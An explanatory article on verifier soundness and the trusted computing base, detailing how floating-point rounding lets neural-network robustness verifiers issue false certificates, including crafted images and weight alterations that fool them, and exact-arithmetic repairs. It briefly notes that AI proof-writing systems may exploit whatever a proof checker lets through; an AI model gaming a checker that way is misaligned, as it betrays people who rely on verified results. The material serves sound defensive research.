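# Soundness failures in verifiers and the trusted computing base

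## What a verification guarantee claims and what it rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property. Testing checks a system on particular inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input of a given kind. Engineers apply formal verification to operating systems, compilers and chips, mathematicians use closely related tools to check theorems, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since the late 2010s. Almost all of this work relies on a *verifier*, a program that tries to decide whether a system has a given property. A *specification* is the formal statement of that property. The verifier is itself software that depends on a compiler and a physical chip, so it can wrongly report that a system has the property.

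### A classifier with two neurons

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the vocabulary concrete. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons of the ReLU type, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score f = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The label is A when the score is zero or more, and B when it is negative. At the input (1, 0) both neurons output 1, so the score is 1 and the label is A. The specification is a robustness claim that every input within distance ε of (1, 0) also gets label A. Distance means the larger of the changes in x₁ and x₂, so these inputs fill a square with sides of length 2ε.

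A ReLU neuron never outputs less than its input, so h₁ + h₂ is at least (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Inside the square, x₁ is at least 1 − ε, so the score is at least 1 − 2ε. The input (1 − ε, 0) reaches that minimum. The claim is therefore true for every ε up to 0.5 and false for any larger ε.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a verifier three possible answers to such a claim: true, false and unknown. The verifier is *sound* if every claim for which it returns "true" is true. It is *complete* if it returns "true" for every true claim. A useless program can have either property, since one that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. The paper also mentions a less trivial program that is complete but not sound, which searches for a misclassified input and returns "true" if it finds none.

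Many practical verifiers for neural networks are sound but incomplete. The simplest technique carries an interval through the network instead of a number. With ε = 0.2, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so the score is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is enough for the proof. With ε = 0.3, each sum can fall to 0.4, so the computed bound is −0.2 and the verifier returns "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is loose because the method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron is lowest when x₂ = −0.3 and the second when x₂ = +0.3, so no single input minimizes both.

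That "unknown" is a nuisance, as are crashes, timeouts, and false alarms, in which the verifier reports a violation that does not exist. They can leave a good system uncertified or waste a week of an engineer's time. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a verifier accept a false claim, for instance by returning "true" for ε = 0.6 even though the input (0.4, 0) has a score of −0.2 and gets label B. Users notice crashes, but they have little reason to investigate a soundness bug because it produces the output they hoped for. A "false" verdict is much easier to audit than a "true" one because it usually comes with a concrete input that anyone can feed to the network.

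### Five premises

Between the verdict "true" and the belief that a system will behave lies an argument with five premises:

1. The formal statement expresses what the user wants.
2. The proof method, or the logic behind it, is sound on paper.
3. The checking program implements that method correctly.
4. The object checked is the object that runs.
5. The compiler, the runtime (the support code that every compiled program needs while it runs) and the hardware behave as the proof assumes.

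The list extends a distinction that Pollack (1997) drew for mathematics in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. Pollack separated the question "is it a theorem?", which a trusted machine can answer, from "what theorem is it?", which no machine can answer because it requires comparing the formal statement with an informal idea in somebody's head.

That second question is premise 1. In the example, the specification covers only small independent changes to two numbers around one point, so it gives no assurance about other kinds of change. It also doesn't require the label to be right. If (1, 0) should be a B, the proof still holds, but the classifier is robustly wrong. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considers this concern about specifications mild in pure mathematics, where the definitions mostly exist already, and serious for real-world systems.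 Paulson criticises proofs in computer security, where people have often modelled protocols in ways that favour the result they wanted.

Premise 2 can fail through a plausible shortcut, such as checking only the corners of the square. If the score were a linear function of the inputs, its lowest value on the square would always occur at a corner, and checking all four would amount to a proof. With ReLU neurons, the score can be lower between corners than at any of them. At ε = 0.6 the corner scores are 0, 0, 2.2 and 2.2, so the corner method returns "true" and misses the violation at (0.4, 0), halfway along an edge. For proof assistants, the programs people use to write and check formal proofs, premise 2 requires at least that the logic be *consistent*, meaning that it cannot prove False, from which every other statement would follow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem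 Prover* (Hales, 2026) recounts Russell's discovery in 1901 that the naive idea of a set leads to contradiction. For Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, Hales points to a 1997 result by Werner that translates a dialect of Lean's underlying logic into standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the dialect would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

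Premise 3 is about code. A correct rule can have an incorrect implementation. For example, in July 2026 a missing check let Lean accept a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to the implementation, not the theory.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because the verified function and the program that runs usually share a name. The proof about the classifier above concerns a function on real numbers, which the program approximates. Szász and colleagues treat the running program as a different mathematical object, which depends on the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order of the arithmetic.

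Premise 5 matters both for what the verifier runs on and for what the verified system runs on once deployed. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of consistency, and notes that a bug in the compiler or runtime could still undermine it. For the deployed system, kirancodes.me documents a zip program verified in Lean that a crafted 156-byte file could break. The fault was in Lean's runtime, which reserved a 23-byte buffer and then tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into it.

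The conclusion needs all five premises. If one is false, the argument fails, but the conclusion may still be true. The corner method returns "true" both at ε = 0.3, where the claim holds, and at ε = 0.6, where it does not, so its verdict carries no information in either case and is correct at 0.3 only by luck. Likewise, when someone finds a soundness bug, the earlier results are not necessarily false, but they are unsupported until someone rechecks them by another method. Assigning each premise a probability and multiplying them would be hard to do well. Pollack saw no useful way to estimate the chance that a software bug has spoiled a large calculation, and good figures for the other premises are no easier to find.

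### The trusted computing base

The *trusted computing base* of a guarantee is all the software, hardware and human judgement whose failure could make the accepted guarantee false. The term comes from military computer security, where the problem was to let people with different clearances share one machine. A 1972 report by James P. Anderson's company for the US Air Force proposed a mechanism to check every access to data. The report required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

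*Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a MITRE Corporation report, defined the base as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. If the base contains every mechanism that matters for security, a proof about the base is enough, however flawed the rest of the system is. Nibaldi therefore wanted designers to leave out every operation not strictly related to security. The report also described a chain of proofs, from a mathematical model of the policy to a formal specification, from the specification to a program, and from the program to machine code. Premises 1 to 3 and part of premise 5 already appear in that chain. Nibaldi's base excluded personnel and administrative procedures, though. The definition used for verification is wider, because the person who writes the specification can invalidate a guarantee just as a faulty chip can.

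Keeping the trusted base small turned out to be hard. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) gives the example of a program that queues files for a printer. The program has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. But the operating-system kernel prevents highly classified programs from modifying less classified files, because that could leak information, so the print program cannot delete the files it has printed. Designers solved this by exempting the program from the rule. Each exempted program then became part of the trusted base along with the kernel, and Rushby observed that nobody had a formal account of what to prove about the combination. In one message-filtering system, verifying the exempted programs took far more effort than the builders had planned.

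Rushby's alternative was the *separation kernel*, an operating-system kernel that makes several programs on one processor behave as if each had its own machine, with fixed communication lines between them. The kernel itself enforces no security policy. A few small components do that, and people can verify them one by one. A working example in Britain occupied about 5,000 words of memory, partly because its designers left out scheduling and banned direct memory access by devices. That was unusually small. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that such kernels tended to become large, complex and unstructured.

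The US Department of Defense (1985) made the idea official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the "Orange Book", which replaced a 1983 edition. The Orange Book required the base to be as simple as its functions allow, and warned that confidence falls as the amount of code in the base grows. Systems with a large, complex base could receive only the lower ratings, however well they did in tests, because no test of something so complex is exhaustive and a later attack might always succeed.

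### Two ways to shrink it

A program that finds proofs is usually long and full of heuristics. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote the automatic prover NQTHM, that for a long time anyone who wanted to believe all of NQTHM's results would have done better to read the proofs than the prover, because the prover was longer. Two designs address this by taking the search out of the trusted computing base, which is possible because checking a finished proof is much simpler than finding one.

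The first is the *LCF design*, named after a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Milner's earlier system stored whole proofs and kept running out of memory, on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each step of a proof and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. A data type called `thm` makes this safe. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, defines the type, and the only ways to obtain a value of it are to take an axiom or to apply one of the kernel's inference rules to existing theorems. One such rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Code outside the kernel can call these functions in any order, but the programming language prevents it from creating a `thm` directly. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) reproduces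 the 1979 preface, which states that "all values of type thm must be theorems". A buggy search procedure may fail or prove something useless, but it can produce a false theorem only if the kernel or the language's type system is wrong.

The second design keeps the proof. N. G. de Bruijn, who built the early proof checker Automath, stressed that a program that only checks whether each step follows a short list of rules can be small even when the proof runs to megabytes. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if it allows independent checking by a small program. A sceptic can write their own checker and then needs to trust only that program and the logic.

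Suppose a large solver has found that the claim about the two-neuron classifier holds for ε = 0.3. Its record could contain three inequalities: h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≥ 0.7. A checker must confirm that the first two are instances of a known fact about ReLU neurons and that the third follows from the specification. It then adds the first two and substitutes the third to obtain f ≥ 0.4. The check does not depend on how the solver found the inequalities. A record that a separate program can check in this way is called a *proof certificate*.

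Stored proofs take up memory and make it harder to keep the checker small. Some logics let a proof replace a long chain of steps with a computation whose result is compared with the expected one, so their checkers must include code for computing. An LCF kernel avoids the storage, but a sceptic can then recheck a result only by running everything again. Which design is better remains in dispute, and in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) still likens stored proofs to a spare car on a trailer. The two designs can be combined, and Pollack recommended writing the independent checker itself in the LCF style.

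Both designs support premise 3. An independent checker also helps somewhat with premise 5, since it can run on another compiler and another chip. Neither design supports premise 1 or 4. They do not even guarantee that the formula on the screen is the one inside the kernel, since the code that parses and prints formulas lies between the two. Pollack thought people discussing LCF systems often missed this.

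### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation in which a number is written as s · 2^e. The *significand* s holds the digits, and the *exponent* e sets the scale. Single precision uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand, and an implied leading 1 gives the significand 24 binary digits. Double precision uses 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the significand, which has 53 digits with the implied 1. When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the machine rounds it, normally to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

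The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow with the size of the numbers. In single precision, the gap just above 1 is about one ten-millionth, and the gap just above 2^24 (16,777,216) is 2. The sum 2^24 + 1 therefore falls in the middle of a gap and rounds back to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, gives 0. Double precision can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the answer is 1. Reordering the calculation as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in either format. Floating-point addition is thus not associative, and a graphics processor that splits a long sum among parallel units may add the pieces in a different order on different runs and return different totals.

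Errors this small can change a label. One example is the classifier with ε = 0.5, the largest value for which the claim is true, given the input x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 3 · 2^−27 (about 0.00000002). The exact score is 0, so the label should be A. In single precision, x₁ + x₂ rounds to 0.5, but x₁ − x₂ rounds to 0.5 − 2^−25 because the numbers just below 0.5 are half as far apart as those just above. If the program computes (h₁ + h₂) − 1, the sum in brackets rounds up to 1, so the score is 0 and the label is A. If it computes (h₁ − 1) + h₂, there is no further rounding, so the score is −2^−25 and the label is B.

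If a verifier returned "true" here, its answer would be correct for the function on real numbers but wrong for one of the two programs. A verifier has *real-arithmetic soundness* if its guarantees hold for the network as an exact function, and *deployed soundness* if they hold for the outputs the running network computes. Szász and colleagues call these theoretical and practical soundness, and prove that the first does not imply the second.

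### Why a rare fault matters more under search

In that example, only inputs with x₁ exactly 0.5 can get the wrong label. A tester who draws inputs uniformly from the square, rounding each to single precision, will land on that edge about once in 33 million draws and might reasonably call the fault negligible. Someone who wants a wrong label will lower x₁ to reduce the score, reach the edge almost immediately, and then only need to try values of x₂. An optimisation algorithm that minimises the score does the same, even if nobody intends to cause a wrong label.

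How much a fault matters therefore depends on how the inputs are chosen. Pollack judged it unlikely that a bug in a compiler or processor would make a proof checker accept a false proof, and incredible that independent platforms would make the same mistake. This reasoning holds for accidents, because thousands of people use a platform every day and a random malfunction is far more likely to crash a checker than to make it give the wrong verdict. It is much weaker when someone selects the proof because it passes. The Orange Book assumed an attacker from the start, but the people who built proof assistants mostly assumed an honest mathematician, and as late as 2022 Paulson remarked that engineering a proof assistant against deliberate deception smacked of paranoia.

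AI systems have made that assumption hard to keep. Hales compares the formal proofs of the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. The first has some 500,000 lines and took about 20 work-years of human labour. AI wrote the second, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, in 11 days, and it has 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so belief in it rests on the statement and the checker. The systems that write such proofs may also exploit whatever the checker lets through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It advises readers to run some tests before they rely on AI-generated code, which in many cases nobody had yet tested systematically. De Moura reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including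 Lean's own kernel, so a model that searches for kernel bugs can now find one that no honest user would have met in a decade.

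## Rounding errors that invalidate robustness certificates

Rounding can invalidate a robustness guarantee in two places. The verifier computes with rounded numbers, so its bounds can be too favourable, which is a failure of premise 3. The network also rounds when it runs, so it can return a label that the exact function in the proof would not, which is a failure of premise 4.

Fixing the first does not fix the second. For the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.5, a verifier that uses exact fractions still returns "true", although one of the two programs outputs B at a point in the square. That verdict is a *false certificate*, a verdict of "robust" for an input when another input within the stated distance is classified differently.

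### Searching for images that break a certificate

Before 2020, people had noticed occasional wrong answers from neural-network verifiers, but nobody had tried to produce them. Jia and Rinard (2020) did so in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify turns the robustness question into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a minimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1, for whether a neuron is off or on). The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for the predicted class's smallest lead over its rivals anywhere within the allowed distance. If that lead is positive, MIPVerify reports that the network is robust.

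The lead around a typical image is far larger than any rounding error, so Jia and Rinard constructed images for which it was almost zero. They darkened a test image and used binary search to find, to within 10^−7, the brightness at which MIPVerify's verdict changed. Just on the robust side of that point, the worst image within the allowed distance barely gets the right label. They obtained this worst image from the verifier, made random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to small patches of it, and kept the changes that reduced the lead. At that scale, rounding makes the network's output vary unpredictably, and some of these variations are large enough to make the label wrong.

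Jia and Rinard tested 32 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 32 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, each on five implementations of the network's convolution layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other methods but produces more rounding error, failed on 7 of the 32 digits and 25 of the 32 photographs. In 18 cases, the running network misclassified the verifier's image without any adjustment.

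One weakness is that nobody had wanted a certificate for those darkened images. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered test images and attacked the certified radius, the distance within which a verifier guarantees a constant label. For a linear classifier, which labels x by the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A computer rounds many times while evaluating this formula. Jin and colleagues moved each input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then sampled nearby floating-point values to look for one that had a different label but was still within that radius of the original input.

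On randomly generated classifiers with up to 100 inputs, this worked about half the time. But the computed distance is also rounded, so some of these inputs may lie just outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues required an upper bound on the true distance to fit inside the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% without this requirement and 0.16% with it. Rounding in the distance measurement therefore accounts for much of the higher rate, though any rate above zero contradicts the guarantee.

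For neural networks, they moved each test image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^−5 until its label changed. They then asked a verifier whether the image was robust at exactly that distance, for which the right answer is "not robust". A verifier built on Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) on an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. β-CROWN, an incomplete verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a network with a single hidden neuron. These tests used only the loose rule.

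In both studies the experimenters chose the image or the radius so that the verdict depended on the last few digits. A user who fixes the radius in advance will rarely encounter such a case. Both papers reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger distance than one claims, say 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because the size of the error depends on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the computed radius reached about 1,000.

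A looser verifier already has a kind of safety margin. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier related to β-CROWN. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the darkened ones. They could make it issue a false certificate only by also designing the network. CROWN merges layers whose neurons are always on by multiplying their weights together in advance, which rounds differently from running the layers one by one. Jia and Rinard set a neuron so close to the threshold for switching on that the rounding difference decided the label.

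### A certifier in exact arithmetic

The hope that a loose bound will absorb rounding errors is most plausible for *Lipschitz-based certification*. The *margin* is the winning class's score minus a rival's score. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a bound on how fast the margin can change, so moving the input by ε changes the margin by at most Lε. An input is robust if, for every rival,

margin > L · ε

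In the two-neuron classifier, the score serves as the margin. Changing both inputs by ε changes each neuron's input by at most 2ε, and there are two neurons, so L = 4 is a valid constant. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the check passes for ε below 0.25, which is half the true limit.

For a deeper network, L is the product of one factor per layer. For every layer but the last, the factor is the *spectral norm* ‖W‖ of the layer's weight matrix W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. For the last layer, it is the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. ReLU neurons add no factor because they never push two values further apart. A quick verifier of this type, usually called a *certifier*, computes these factors once and then needs only a few multiplications per image. Distance here is Euclidean, unlike in the two-neuron example.

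Simple as the check is, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in the implementation that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published with the method in 2021:

- When the code rescaled a vector to length 1, it divided by the length plus 10^−9, to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with small weights, the added amount swamped the length and L came out too small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly affects the true L. The certifier then reported that the network was both correct and robust at distance 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images. They found misclassified neighbours for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
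- The code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every distance, although a tie is the decision boundary itself.
- With weights of about 10^−38, rounding turned L into 0, and the code certified everything.

Only the third fault is a rounding error. The method also had a flaw. It estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Leino and colleagues had used power iteration during training, where an estimate is good enough.

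Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that the code meets a formal definition of robustness. The code uses fractions of unlimited precision and computes upper bounds on the norms by *Gram iteration*. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm but is often much larger. Gram iteration tightens this bound by repeatedly replacing the matrix M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is exactly ‖M‖². After n steps, it takes the Frobenius norm and then n square roots, which undo the squaring and also shrink the overestimate. For a matrix of rank r, the overestimate falls from a factor of at most √r to at most r^(1/2^(n+1)), which is about 1.0006 for r = 128 and n = 12.

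The resulting certifier certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code it replaced. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds to certify. Apart from a few textbook facts about matrices that the proof assumes, this deals with rounding in the certifier. It doesn't cover rounding in the network itself, because the specification describes a network that runs in real arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues left that gap for future work.

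### What the network's own rounding can do

Nobody knew whether the gap mattered, because L overstates the network's sensitivity and that slack might have covered the network's rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using Tobler and colleagues' three networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST.

The first search looked for pairs of differently classified points where the verified certifier would pass one point even though the other lay within the certified distance. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary with a standard attack, and bisected back towards the image. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs per network. Slack therefore does not make the certificates sound, but the distances were only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6.

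The second search looked for failures that a user would care about, in which a certified test image has a differently classified image within the standard distance (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). Both images had to consist of ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found no such failures on the three networks.

Murray then gave the attacker control of the weights. Starting from the MNIST network, he added a constant of 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. The two changes cancel in exact arithmetic, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active, but not in single precision, where numbers near 10^6 are 0.0625 apart. Adding 10^6 to 0.02 gives 1,000,000.02, which rounds to 1,000,000, and subtracting 10^6 then gives 0. The same steps turn 0.04 into 0.0625.

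This rounding is enough to change a label. Suppose class A's score is the sum of two hidden neurons with values 0.03 and 0.03, and class B's score is a single neuron with value 0.04. The network should choose A, which scores 0.06 to B's 0.04. With the constant added, A's neurons both round to 1,000,000, and B's rounds to 1,000,000.0625. The output layer subtracts 2,000,000 from A's sum and 1,000,000 from B's value, leaving A with 0 and B with 0.0625, so the network chooses B.

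L stays the same throughout, because it depends on the difference between the outputs for two inputs, and a constant drops out of a difference. The exact-arithmetic certifier therefore treats the two networks almost identically. The altered network had 98.33% test accuracy, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another 8-bit image within that distance that the network classified differently. With constants of 3 × 10^6 and 4 × 10^6, the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These are lower bounds, since the search can miss examples. (Jia and Rinard's network for CROWN was also a deliberate construction, and other people have built networks to exploit a solver's numerics.)

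Choosing a larger L would not help. Two inputs can be as close as the number format allows and still fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. Their outputs then differ by a fixed amount, which no constant multiple of the distance between the inputs can bound.

### A bound on the network's rounding error

Murray's repair keeps the exact network's L and bounds separately how far the running network can depart from the exact one. It starts from the standard model of floating-point error. If fl(x ∘ y) is the computed result of an addition or multiplication, then

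fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u

In single precision, u is 2^−24. η matters only for products extremely close to zero, where it is at most 2^−150. Murray carries it through the derivation, but it is left out below. The model also fails if a number overflows the format, so the method first checks that no input within distance ε can cause an overflow at any layer.

A neuron adds up n products. Each product goes through at most n roundings, whatever the order of addition, so its relative error is at most γ = (1 + u)^n − 1, which is roughly nu. Rounding therefore has the same effect as replacing the weight matrix W with W + Δ, where no entry changes by more than γ times its size.

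Let z be the exact values that enter a layer, ẑ the computed values, and d = ẑ − z the deviation so far. The deviation after multiplying by the weights is

(W + Δ)ẑ − Wz = Wd + Δẑ

Wd is the inherited error, which has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖d‖. Δẑ is the new rounding error, which has length at most γ · ‖|W|‖ · ‖ẑ‖, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values and ‖ẑ‖ is at most ‖z‖ + ‖d‖. Adding the layer's bias b causes one more rounding, which raises γ slightly to κ = γ + u(1 + γ) and adds u‖b‖ to the bound. The ReLU step is exact and cannot increase the error.

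This gives a bound Dₖ on the deviation after layer k. It needs a bound rₖ on the size of the exact values, which starts at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε:

rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ rₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖

Dₖ = (‖Wₖ‖ + κ‖|Wₖ|‖) Dₖ₋₁ + κ‖|Wₖ|‖ rₖ₋₁ + u‖bₖ‖, with D₀ = 0

Each layer multiplies the old error by roughly its spectral norm and adds an amount proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. Doing the same for the two competing rows of the last layer gives a bound on the error in the margin. Let E₀ be that bound at the image x itself and E₁ the bound that holds for every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

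computed margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E₁

exact margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x − Lε

exact margin at x ≥ computed margin at x − E₀

L appears only in the middle line, where both margins are exact. Putting the lines together gives the strengthened check:

computed margin at x > L · ε + E₀ + E₁

E₀ + E₁ is the safety allowance missing from the "claim a little less" fix, and it is calculated from the actual weights. In the altered MNIST network, the last hidden layer has 128 neurons with values near 10^6, which form a vector of length about 1.1 × 10^7. Since κ is about 7.7 × 10^−6, the new error in the last layer is about 87 times the size of the output weights. If the vector had length 10, the factor would be about 0.00008. The strengthened check rejects every false certificate that Murray found. For the altered networks, it certifies none of the test images it was tried on.

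Murray used Rocq, a proof assistant, to verify a theorem about networks computed with rounding, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues have verified code, but their theorem is about networks computed with exact arithmetic. No one has yet combined verified code with a verified theorem that accounts for rounding. Murray's theorem also assumes standard rounding, which real software does not always follow. For example, Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces the tiniest single-precision numbers with zero.

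### Outward rounding and its price

*Interval arithmetic with outward rounding* is the older way to keep a calculation safe. The program replaces each number with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact answer always lies inside. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 becomes the interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2. Subtracting 2^24 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the correct answer, 1. Jin and colleagues proved that a certifier can safely report the lower end of a radius computed this way. When they did so for their random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to zero under both rules.

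A verifier's interval can contain the exact answer but miss the value the network computes. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) give a double-precision example. Interval arithmetic on (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives exactly 2^53 + 2, since nothing rounds. A program that adds the same numbers in a different order, as (2^53 + 1) + 1, gets 2^53, which lies outside the interval. The slides announce two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, designed to cover different orders of addition.

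ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, accounts for rounding in both its own arithmetic and the network's. Its DeepPoly method gives each neuron an upper and a lower bound as linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons, then substitutes these expressions back, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the inputs. GPUPoly, the version for graphics processors, rounds its own intervals outward. It also widens each product by one unit in the last place to allow for the network's rounding. These allowances accumulate across the width and depth of the network.

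Murray compared the two approaches on networks for five image datasets, including two versions of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. As shipped, GPUPoly's single-precision mode also does its analysis in single precision, and it verifies almost nothing on four of the five datasets. Murray therefore built a more generous variant that does the analysis in double precision and underestimates the network's rounding error. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool verified as robust. "Measured" refers to a version of Murray's check that also runs the network in double precision before deployment and uses the observed difference to tighten the bounds.

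| Dataset | Murray, exact network | Murray, single precision | Murray, measured | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, generous variant | GPUPoly, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
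| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Making Murray's check sound for single precision lowers verified accuracy by less than three points on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it loses more than half. The CIFAR-10 loss is larger because the input vector is longer relative to ε, with a ratio of about 207, compared with 35 on EMNIST-ByClass. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, while the allowance Lε grows only with ε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the two networks have the same hidden layers. Murray also computed the spectral norms in double precision with tracked errors, which cut the work for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. Each image then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the generous GPUPoly variant on a data-centre graphics card.

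The two tools were not tested under quite the same conditions. GPUPoly measures distance differently and had to cover a smaller region, which makes its task easier, but the networks were trained with a method designed to keep L small, which suits Murray's check. Accounting for the network's rounding doesn't worsen either tool's results in double precision, but in half precision, with 16 bits per number, neither tool verifies any images.

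Complete verifiers are harder to repair. Some solvers handle mixed-integer programs in exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard doubted that they would be fast enough, and an exact answer would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. FMIPVerify, a 2024 tool, instead adds intervals to the mixed-integer program to account for the network's rounding. Murray notes that its published tests used images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his. Jia and Rinard suggested changing the network so that every exact output is a multiple of a fixed step, with the step more than twice the largest possible error. Rounding the computed output to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact value.

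Other researchers verify the network's code instead of its mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 test problems with networks written in ordinary C, so that general-purpose program verifiers can analyse their actual floating-point operations. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes falls, because 1 + |x| can round up by more than x has grown, so a proof that relies on the function always rising would fail for the code. The largest networks in the set have about 170,000 parameters, and according to Murray, the program verifiers solve few of the problems. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) proposes constraint solvers as another way to close the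 gap between theoretical soundness and floating-point implementations.

### Whether natural networks need the repair

One can reasonably argue that none of this matters for a normally trained network run in single precision. Murray searched about 22,500 certified images on the three natural networks and found no false certificates at the standard distances. The failures he found on those networks involved distances of at most 2 × 10^−6. Changing one pixel of an 8-bit image by one level moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004, which is some 2,000 times as far, so no two different 8-bit images are close enough together to produce such a failure.

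The argument weakens in half precision, where Murray found false certificates at distances of up to 9 × 10^−3, more than twice that one-level change. Many accelerators add up half-precision products in single precision, so their errors may be smaller, but no one has extended the theory to this case yet.

It also depends on knowing where the weights came from. The certificate includes no check that the rounding errors are small, and the altered MNIST network would look normal to anyone who tested its accuracy and computed its L. A company that downloads a network and relies on its certified robustness has no grounds to assume that the network was trained naturally.

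For most of the networks in the table, there is now little practical reason to skip the repair, since the stronger guarantee lowers the MNIST result by 0.23 points and adds a few milliseconds per image. The choice is less clear for CIFAR-10. Someone who trained that network could reasonably keep the exact-arithmetic certificates and search for counterexamples, as long as they claim only real-arithmetic soundness.

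## Networks and test cases built to make a verifier fail

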